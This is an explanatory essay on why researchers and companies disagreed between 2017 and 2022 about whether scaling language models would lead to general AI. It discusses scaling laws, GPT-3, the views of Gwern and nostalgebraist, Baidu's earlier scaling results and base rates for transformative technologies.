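# Why researchers and companies disagreed about how far scaling language models would take AI

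## What the disagreement was about and who was on each side

Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers and technology companies disagreed about how far artificial intelligence would get by scaling language models, which means training them with more parameters, data and computation while leaving their basic design largely unchanged. A small group thought it would get very far. They gave a substantial probability to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that scaling simple, general learning systems is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. Most of the group worked at the laboratory OpenAI, and several of them left to found a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021.

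Most researchers who worked on language doubted the hypothesis, and the incumbents mostly acted as if they doubted it too. The incumbents were the large technology companies established before the language-model boom: Google (with DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Baidu. The disagreement mattered because proponents thought scaling might lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many doubters also expected AI to change the world eventually, but by some method other than scaling.

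### The basic concepts

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model only predicts the next token across a large, varied body of text. Until about 2020, developers usually followed it with fine-tuning, a second stage that used thousands or more worked examples of a single task. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward when the result is good, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. DeepMind used this method for its Go-playing programs.

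Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern described what different levels of loss mean in practice. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, and one that has learned how often each letter and the space occur has a loss of about 5. At around 2 bits, a model's sentences start to make sense. Gwern put human performance at roughly 0.7 bits.

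Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly six per parameter per token of training text. Gwern gives GPT-3's total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations a second.

### Three claims inside one belief

"Believing in scaling" ran together three claims:

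- (a) loss falls predictably as scale grows;
- (b) lower loss brings general ability;
- (c) that ability soon transforms society.

The easiest claim to accept was that loss falls predictably as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported training many models of different sizes at OpenAI and finding that loss fell along a smooth curve, by about 5 per cent with each doubling of the parameters. They saw no sign of the trend bending, though they noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues at Baidu with having already described such predictable behaviour in 2017. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model that can change from one regime to another,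 not as a universal theorem.

Inferring general ability from lower loss takes a further step, because loss is an average over all text and most text is easy to predict. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random and a model that always gets the pronoun right differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Proponents found this encouraging because, if the last small reductions in loss require understanding, a model that keeps reducing its loss has to acquire it. Doubters used the same fact to argue that a model might keep reducing its loss for a very long time by absorbing more phrases and facts, without ever reaching the part that requires reasoning. Gwern listed this among the reasons for doubt, along with the possibilities that the necessary text did not exist or that abstraction needed a different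 design.

OpenAI's own researchers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), wrote cautiously in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks" and that it was "plausible" that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples would also grow with scale. They built GPT-3 to test this. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 64.3 per cent with no examples in its prompt and 71.2 per cent with several, which matched or beat models fine-tuned for the task under the same conditions. It still struggled with some reading-comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. A careful reader in 2020 could therefore accept that scale had produced a surprising amount of ability and still doubt that it would produce the abilities still missing.

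A person could also accept both of those claims and reject the one about society. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and later the chief executive of Anthropic, what would follow if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work). Amodei guessed that machines "could probably make things happen pretty fast", but with "huge uncertainty". He pointed out that science had suffered from diminishing returns and that biological experiments can't run faster than the biology allows. He still separated ability from social effect in February 2026, when Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed him on why the economy had not changed more. Amodei described one fast exponential in what the models could do and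 another, downstream of it, in how quickly firms adopted them.

Researchers did in fact split along these lines. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who publish in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that studies language by computer, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side on each statement, these shares agreed:

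| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the industrial revolution did | 73% |

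So a large majority of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society, but a large majority also rejected the claim that scaling would be sufficient. The wording explains part of the gap between these results. "Practically any important problem" is a strong claim that even a moderate proponent of scaling might reject, while "could plausibly" within a century is a weak one, and the statement about society does not mention language models. The survey also had only 327 qualifying respondents, about 5 per cent of those eligible, and Americans were heavily over-represented. It is still the best direct measurement of academic opinion before ChatGPT, and it shows that the field did not simply expect AI to come to nothing.

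### Belief, spending and public statement

People's beliefs, organisations' spending and the public statements of both are separate things, and the evidence about each comes from different sources.

Few records show what people privately believed, but OpenAI later published some emails in its dispute with Elon Musk, an early backer. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who later became one of the best-known proponents of scaling, wrote to Musk that solving "concepts" would not deliver AI by itself because other problems would remain. OpenAI (2024) also says its leaders came to realise that AGI would take far more resources than they had first imagined. The belief that scale mattered most seems to have grown within OpenAI after its founding.

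Spending is easier to document than belief, but it doesn't reliably show what a company believed about scaling. According to the investors' newsletter *The Openness of AI*, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and $120 million in 2019 and 2020 together. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, half of it as credits for its own cloud service. A company that gave the scaling hypothesis one chance in ten might well invest that much for a share in the outcome, particularly if it could pay partly in credits that cost it less than cash. Conversely, a company whose staff believed in the hypothesis may hold back for other reasons, so Google's reluctance to bet heavily on its own invention need not reflect what its scientists thought.

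Public statements about AGI may not show what the speakers believed, because they were made with an audience in mind. Before OpenAI had any real business model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a room of people that AGI would take care of the profits once it arrived. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) recounts that when they laughed, he said they were welcome to, but that it was "what I actually believe is gonna happen". He may have meant it, but he was also running a company that needed investors, which gave him reason to say so whether or not he believed it. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, gives a less guarded sign of opinion inside the company. Employees voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half of them bet on its arriving within 15 years.

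### From the transformer to ChatGPT

All the models in question are based on the transformer, a neural network that relates the words of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), most of them at Google, already an established company, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* as an advance in machine translation. The transformer mattered for scaling because its calculations can run side by side on many processors, so it trains much faster than earlier designs. The best translation model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

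At that point OpenAI had about 55 staff and was not a language-model company. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that its agenda centred on reinforcement learning and closely resembled DeepMind's. Around this time he wrote an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his account to Patel, he argued in it that clever methods matter little compared with a few ingredients, chiefly computation, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. The memo covered robots and game-playing systems as much as language.

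GPT-1, with about 100 million parameters, followed in June 2018, according to Contrary Research's history of OpenAI. Google's BERT, about three times as large, came out the same year and set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" towards bigger language models. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Nvidia then passed it with 8 billion, Google with 11 billion in its T5 model, and Microsoft with 17 billion in early 2020. Building the largest model did not show that a company was a proponent of scaling, since the incumbents were ahead on size when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020.

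GPT-3 changed that in May 2020, at ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) singled out its ability to perform tasks from a few examples or none, which the much smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked. Participants in a workshop reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Yet other organisations did not rush to build models of that size. Gwern, who had expected the gains from scaling to shrink before 100 billion parameters, noted in late October 2020 that no other organisation had yet passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model.

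Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who helped write the scaling-laws paper, went on to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Fortune compared the release to the arrival of Netscape Navigator, the browser through which most people discovered an internet that already existed.

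The organisations took different positions on the three claims. The OpenAI group published the evidence that loss was predictable and bet the laboratory on models gaining general ability, but its members disagreed about how soon society would feel the effects. Baidu's researchers had published similar evidence about loss earlier, but the company had no model near GPT-3's size in 2020. DeepMind shared OpenAI's ambition to build AGI, but Gwern judged from the outside that neither it nor Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, believed in the scaling hypothesis as Sutskever and Amodei did. Microsoft built large models and financed OpenAI's, which shows that it wanted the technology but little about how likely its executives thought the claims were to be true. The contemporary evidence is thinnest for Meta, whose laboratory Gwern counted among the uninterested. Academic language researchers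 surveyed in 2022 were divided over how much ability the models could acquire, but largely agreed that scale alone would not be enough.

### How large the gap was

The best-known figure for the early proponents' confidence comes from Amodei's conversation with Patel. Amodei said that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, "this was a 50/50 thing", and that he claimed success was "much more likely than anyone thinks". If that is right, the original disagreement was between people who gave scaling roughly even odds and people who gave it low odds, and neither side needed to be certain.

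Amodei was recalling this seven years later, after his company had grown rich on the outcome, so his account deserves some caution. His dates in the same interview are inconsistent, since he places his memo in 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would make it 2018. It is also unclear what had a 50 per cent chance. He might have meant that bigger models would keep gaining ability, or that they would become what he now calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a far stronger claim.

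Notes of a talk with Amodei, published as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), offer some support for this. The talk was about the risks of AI and the safety research he wanted to see, and the time left before AGI was discussed only near the end, as a reason why that research mattered. According to the notes, AGI could take a long time if it needed much more computing power or many new breakthroughs. It could also come soon if "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling" were enough, and the risk would then be much higher. The notes paraphrase Amodei instead of quoting him and give no probability for either case, but they show that he considered scaling a real possibility and thought safety research more urgent if it worked.

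The doubters' views are even harder to measure, since nobody asked a representative group for a probability in 2019. "Than anyone thinks" is Amodei's impression of other people's views, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked their respondents to guess what share of their peers would endorse the strong statement about scaling. The average guess was 47 per cent, but only 17 per cent endorsed it.

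Even so, the gap between even odds and low odds is large. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubter gave the hypothesis a 5 per cent chance. To reach 50 per cent, the doubter would need evidence nineteen times as probable if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. A smooth curve of falling loss might not be such evidence, because it would look much the same if models never learned to reason.

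### Six explanations

Observers have offered six main explanations for why the two sides stood so far apart:

- Proponents had better evidence, because they had measured how models improved with scale and took the trend seriously.
- Doubters reasoned from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and very few technologies have ever transformed society.
- Doubters expected the exponential trend to level off, as many fast-growing trends have done.
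- Groupthink, premature agreement under pressure to conform, took hold inside the laboratories or among their critics; IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, describes the company's scale-first outlook as more than a technical conclusion.
- Incentives differed, since a start-up with little to lose could stake everything on one idea while an incumbent had products, budgets and a reputation to protect.
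- The proponents were lucky, and hindsight has made a reasonable gamble look like foresight.

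## The explanation from evidence: measured scaling trends

Proponents of scaling usually explain the disagreement by saying that measurements showed language models improving steadily with scale, and that most of the field gave this public evidence too little weight. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever recalling that people in machine learning did not believe anyone could train large neural networks. He said the ideas already existed, but the field didn't have enough labelled data, enough computing power, or the conviction that existing methods would work once it had both. Gwern agreed, and thought the progress of the 2010s had been easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people.

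The evidence from measured scaling trends does not fully explain the disagreement, because it did not always come before belief in scaling and did not clearly persuade most of the people who saw it.

### A belief older than the published curves

Amodei wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" before OpenAI had published any scaling law. He told Patel that he thinks he listed seven factors that matter:

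- the raw amount of computation;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality of the data and the breadth of what it covers;
- the length of training;
- an objective that can keep rewarding improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning;
- two related factors, normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable during training.

The list does not include new methods for particular problems, although Amodei recalled that people at the time worked on reasoning separately from language models.

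Amodei has dated the memo both to 2017 and to the release of GPT-1, which came in June 2018. Elsewhere in the interview he says his colleague Alec Radford "was doing GPT-1" in 2017, so he may mean the project rather than its release. The memo seems never to have been published, so his memory is the only source for its date and contents. On either date, he wrote it at least a year and a half before Kaplan and colleagues published their curves, so his belief cannot have come from those curves.

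Amodei did have earlier, rougher evidence. He had worked at Baidu before OpenAI, and in 2016 he was first author of a paper on the company's speech-recognition system. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) cites that paper for an early power law, in which the errors of a model fixed at 68 million parameters fell along a regular curve as the training data grew.

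Amodei also described to Patel what he had seen at OpenAI. He said GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, perhaps a billion words, much of it fan fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did not carry over well to other tasks. GPT-2 learned from a broader range of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and he said the ability then began to carry over. Amodei remembers giving the model a list of houses with their prices and floor areas and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It did this badly, he says, but nobody had trained it to do it.

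Observations like these could reasonably sway someone who saw them firsthand, but they were anecdotes, and few people outside the laboratory had seen them. To that extent, proponents had different evidence from outsiders, who can't be blamed for discounting what they had never been shown.

Proponents also often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up beating methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Amodei regards this as basically his own hypothesis. But Sutton is not enthusiastic about language models. Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrases his objection as being that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments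 to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the companies may be scaling the wrong thing. A person could therefore fully accept the historical pattern and still expect language models to fall short.

### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

In the 2020 scaling-laws paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The text was about 23 billion tokens from 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of text (from 22 million tokens upwards), the shape of the network and the length of training, and measured the loss on pages held back from training.

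When neither of the other two factors was holding the model back, the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities. For training compute the formula is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, used as efficiently as possible, and L is the loss in nats per token. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The exponent, 0.050, gives the rate of improvement. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is roughly a million. The same arithmetic for all three exponents gives:

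| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

The compute trend could encourage some readers because it is a straight line on logarithmic axes across eight orders of magnitude, which is very rare in machine learning. It could discourage others because each further 11 per cent reduction in loss costs about ten times as much as the last, unless computing gets cheaper.

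Kaplan and colleagues also found evidence that partly supported the claim that clever design matters little. At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of a transformer made almost no difference: a network of six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48 narrower ones. The choice of basic design did matter, however. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, did as well as transformers near the start of a passage but could not match them further in. The paper also found that as loss on web pages fell, loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel.

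"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no solid theory of why the laws held. It called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious" and warned that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. It also found that two of its formulas would eventually contradict each other. In compute-efficient training, the amount of text grows so slowly with compute that the compute formula ends up predicting a lower loss than the text formula allows. The paper put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though it said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text.

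The 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its measured trends would break down at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. It described that point as many orders of magnitude away, which was true of the models in the paper. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### GPT-3 as a test of the curve

GPT-3 allowed a direct check, because it used far more compute than any model in the scaling-laws paper. It landed close to the line. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the formula that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 family of models, again with C in petaflop/s-days:

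L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The formula, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.048), gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. With a thousand times more compute, the loss would be 1.24, or 28 per cent lower. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, fitted to much smaller models, gives 1.76 for GPT-3, which is within 2 per cent of the first formula's figure.

Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30 per cent fall would bring, given how much new ability the 50 per cent fall had brought. The comparison seems to mix units. Gwern read GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 off a graph and took its base-2 logarithm to get a loss of 3.32 bits. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser as unsure of the next token as the model is. But the formula for GPT-3 gives the loss in nats, as its close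 match with Kaplan and colleagues' formula indicates. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25 per cent. The perplexity fell by nearly half, from 10 to about 5.6.

The correction does not weaken Gwern's argument and may strengthen it. If loss fell by 25 per cent between GPT-2 and GPT-3, then the 28 per cent fall that the formula predicted for a thousandfold increase in compute would be a step of about the same size, rather than a smaller one. The extrapolation was less secure. It predicted a loss of 1.24, well below the 1.7 at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down, and GPT-3 was already almost exactly at that level. A reader in 2020 who accepted every part of their paper could have concluded either that the trend would continue for some time or that it was nearly finished. The GPT-3 results did not show the curve bending, but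 whether it would bend later was a separate dispute.

OpenAI later used the method to forecast GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, adding a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and it proved accurate. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders could not repeat the test. The result is still much better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, and it strongly supports the claim that loss falls predictably.

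### The recipe that changed

The curves held up better than the advice researchers drew from them. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

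This advice seems to conflict with the table above, in which adding text cuts the loss faster than adding parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after fewer tokens and fewer training steps than a small one. The paper also attributes very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised earlier scaling recommendations, finding that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each. By that standard, GPT-3 and its successors were too large for the amount of text used to train them. In a follow-up essay that May, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern concluded that the largest existing models were undertrained and predicted that parameter counts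 would stop rising while developers trained models of the same size on enough text.

The correction gave doubters no reason to expect less from scaling, although it replaced a central recommendation of the scaling-laws paper after barely two years. The error was in how to divide the compute, and once it was fixed, the same reduction in loss took less compute.

### From predicting text to understanding it

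None of these measurements shows that a model with a low loss is intelligent. Kaplan and colleagues left that question open and called for work on whether a falling loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They compared the smooth curve to economic growth, since you can't tell from the steady total which inventions produced it.

Proponents linked loss to ability by arguing that the last reductions in loss require understanding. Once a model has learned spelling, common words and which words go together, it can avoid its remaining errors only by tracking what the text is about. To predict how a story continues, it must keep track of who is still alive. To predict whether ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or "freeze", it needs some grasp of cold. If it could predict every kind of text as well as a person can, including conversations, exam answers and mathematics lessons, it would be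 hard to say what understanding it still lacked.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests how this might happen inside a network, using addition as an example. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up. With a small body of text, memorising the sums is therefore easier, so the network does that. A large enough body of text contains more sums than any network could store, and past some point the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them all, so training favours it. If this is right, more data and bigger models would change what a network learns, as well as how much.

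Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument unconvincing and said it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has other methods that would solve any problem in theory, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody expects to build because it needs unlimited computing power. Perfect prediction might require intelligence but be unachievable in practice, if the scaling curves were so flat that models had to grow by a hundred orders of magnitude. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind far more than logic did. According to Gwern, nobody had made quantitative predictions of where the new abilities would appear, and nobody could say what the next fall in loss would bring.

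It was even unclear how far models were from human performance at predicting text. Gwern's best guess was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. Extending the scaling formula, he estimated that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. Converting the units gives a different impression. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their text, and at that rate GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already below Gwern's figure of about 0.7 for people. These figures come from different texts and different kinds of test, so they don't establish that GPT-3 predicted text better than people, but they do mean that nobody could say with confidence at what level of loss understanding would begin.

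### An objection from a close observer

The sharpest criticism of this step came from someone who accepted nearly everything before it. The blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, had used each new GPT model as it appeared and had read tens of thousands of samples of their output. The essay breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Loss will go on falling as developers add compute and data.
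2. It might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, the part that no pattern can predict.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough, at scales people can afford, to make models noticeably smarter.

The blogger agreed with the first three steps and disputed the fourth. The first three could all be true even if most of the abilities that matter appeared only with the last small reduction in loss, which no affordable model would reach. According to nost, enthusiasts believed the fourth step only because GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2. The whole case for near-term progress therefore depended on whether people had made that single comparison well.

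OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The blogger nost argued that a larger model that does better on such a test may be better at the task, or only better at working out from the examples what the task is. As evidence, nost cited experiments by another blogger, janus, on translation from French. Without examples, the model often failed because it repeated the French or printed a blank line instead of attempting a translation. Apparently the model could already translate, and the examples only made clear that it should.

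The essay's most awkward fact for enthusiasts was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of OpenAI's tests. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on each task, while GPT-3 had only been given a prompt. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or several hundred times the parameters had improved performance very little. When the essay was written, in July 2021, its author thought nobody knew which explanation was right.

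That November, nost added a note that softened the point. Other researchers had already shown that GPT models could match BERT models of similar size if a program tuned the prompt automatically, which suggests that the models could do more than hand-written prompts had shown. Nost had also claimed that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow, but conceded in a second note that performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two tasks in early results from BIG-Bench, a large shared collection of tests. By then nost no longer endorsed everything in the essay.

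The objection is still an accurate description of the evidence in 2020 and 2021. Researchers had measured loss across eight orders of magnitude, but their evidence about ability came from a handful of models and from tests that were hard to interpret. By 2023 OpenAI could also forecast at least one ability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that its researchers predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, by extrapolating from smaller models. Nobody had such a forecast when GPT-3 appeared, so a person could take the 2020 measurements seriously and still be doubtful.

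### Why Baidu did not make the same bet

Baidu is the best test of whether such evidence was enough, because its researchers had curves like OpenAI's two years earlier. Hestness and colleagues trained leading models in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the available data, roughly doubling the subset each time. The experiments used the equivalent of about 50 years of computing on a single graphics processor. In all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. In language modelling, two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same exponent.

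By December 2017, Baidu's researchers knew that improvement was predictable and that model design had very little effect on its rate. They wrote that their results showed how important it was to keep scaling computation. But Baidu did not attempt anything on the scale of GPT-3 in the next few years.

Part of the reason may be that these curves, though similar, were less encouraging. They related error to data, not compute, so they gave no formula for what a given budget would buy. Most of the networks were older, recurrent kinds, which became harder to train as the data grew and tended to depart from the trend. Language also looked like the least promising of the four fields. The exponent for word-level models was 0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by only 4 or 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. In speech recognition the exponent was about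 0.3, and ten times the data halved the error. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly.

They also wanted something different from the result than OpenAI did. Much of their discussion is practical advice for people building products on how to spot a fault when a model departs from its expected curve, decide whether more data is worth collecting, and compare designs on small datasets to save computation. They then asked how researchers might beat the power law by finding methods with a steeper exponent, and thought the possible gains for language were immense. That was a sensible response to a shallow curve, whereas OpenAI accepted the curve and paid for more scale.

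The measured trends didn't settle whether to put more resources into larger models or more data. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grows more slowly than the data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that the data could grow more slowly than the model, and noted the conflict. Hoffmann and colleagues later got a result between the two.

The Baidu case shows that seeing the curves was not enough to make everyone a believer in scaling, though differences in evidence may still explain part of the disagreement. In 2017 Baidu's researchers had evidence about loss but none about the broad abilities that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would later display, so their restraint may have been a fair reading of their own results. Their paper also records only what they thought, not what Baidu's management made of it or whether management read it at all.

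### What the rivals lacked

By the end of May 2020, OpenAI had published the compute curves and the GPT-3 results, so other large laboratories could no longer cite a lack of public evidence as an excuse. DeepMind and Google Brain had the hardware, money and people to respond at once but did not, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes to a lack of conviction.

Gwern thought Google Brain and DeepMind lacked faith in scaling for different reasons. Google Brain was too practical, and was interested in large models mainly for products such as Google Translate. DeepMind held what Gwern called the weak scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence is made up of separate abilities, as the brain is made up of parts. Researchers must find the right algorithm for each ability before it is worth scaling up, and computing power matters because it speeds up that search. DeepMind would therefore spend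 heavily on a design that already worked, as it had with its game-playing systems, but would not expect a language model to gain the missing abilities simply by growing.

This account comes from a critic who knew the laboratories only from outside. Gwern's own quotations from people who worked there suggest that their views were closer to OpenAI's than the account implies. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind said that when systems with memory are trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, they pick up the ability to learn new ones, whatever their exact design: "it's something that just happens". That is close to the proponents' view of GPT-3. At Google, the research director Peter Norvig said that computing power was probably the biggest reason neural networks had finally succeeded. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, regretted that ordinary processors had stopped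 improving quickly just as faster ones became most important for machine learning. Gwern also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the few people who had foreseen the progress of the 2010s.

None of these remarks was about language models or claimed that scaling would be enough. But they make it unlikely that the rivals failed to see the value of compute. The disagreement was over the narrower question of whether one simple method trained on text deserved most of a laboratory's compute. Published curves could inform that judgement but not settle it. Factors unrelated to evidence could also influence it, such as what a company already sold and what it stood to lose.

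In the essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy after GPT-3, let alone start an arms race, and predicted that OpenAI's competitors would not admit their mistake until it was too late to catch up. This soon proved wrong. In May 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling, and listed half a dozen large models they had built, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Several organisations had made their own versions of GPT-3. But Gwern thought most researchers in the field were still uninterested or hostile.

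The full race began after ChatGPT, which by Gwern's later account frightened the large companies into releasing what they had been holding back. But rivals had already started building within two years of GPT-3, while the public was paying little attention. They gained the conviction they had lacked in 2020 once they had more results to look at.

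## The explanation from rarity: few technologies transform society

People who studied the same scaling curves could still disagree about where scaling would lead if they started with different expectations. Inventors and investors have announced far more transformative technologies than have arrived, so a sensible person might give any new candidate a low probability of transforming society and want strong evidence before raising it. This is reasoning from a base rate, and the answer depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a person chooses to count.

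A common response to predictions of transformative AI this century was that they were wild claims and needed really good arguments. Even people who expected a great deal from AI accepted this as a fair starting point. Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy called it a "very reasonable first reaction" in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*.

### How many technologies have done it

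Economists have a name, general-purpose technology, for inventions such as electricity that spread through a whole economy. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six tests for one:

- it develops together with the technologies that support it;
- it makes many later inventions possible;
- some of those inventions change society, politics and the economy;
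- it has no close substitute;
- people use it across most of the economy;
- it starts out crude and improves over a long time.

In *Economic Transformations*, the same three economists, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, had earlier traced such technologies through 10,000 years of history. They listed 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. That averages one every four or five centuries, so any particular candidate looks very unlikely to qualify.

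The entries are heavily concentrated in recent centuries, however. Ten came before the late eighteenth century and fourteen after it, so the recent rate is about one every 16 years. At that rate, a new general-purpose technology around 2020 would not have been unusual.

Scholars also disagree about how many technologies qualify. Bekar and colleagues note that some recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, less certainly, computing and communications. That is closer to one a century. In his review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr asked why its list included ships and printing presses but not the screw, the pulley or the lever (Mokyr (2006), in *Economic Transformations*).

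A more serious problem for the base-rate argument is that nobody has counted the failures. The list gives the number of successes per century, but a doubter judging language models in 2020 needed to know what share of promising technologies succeed. Bekar and colleagues give one clear failure, hydrogen fuel cells, which had many features of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough to spread. They also say that inventors built computers and the internet for narrower uses, and that people were surprised when these became general-purpose technologies. The transformer also began with a narrower use, translation.

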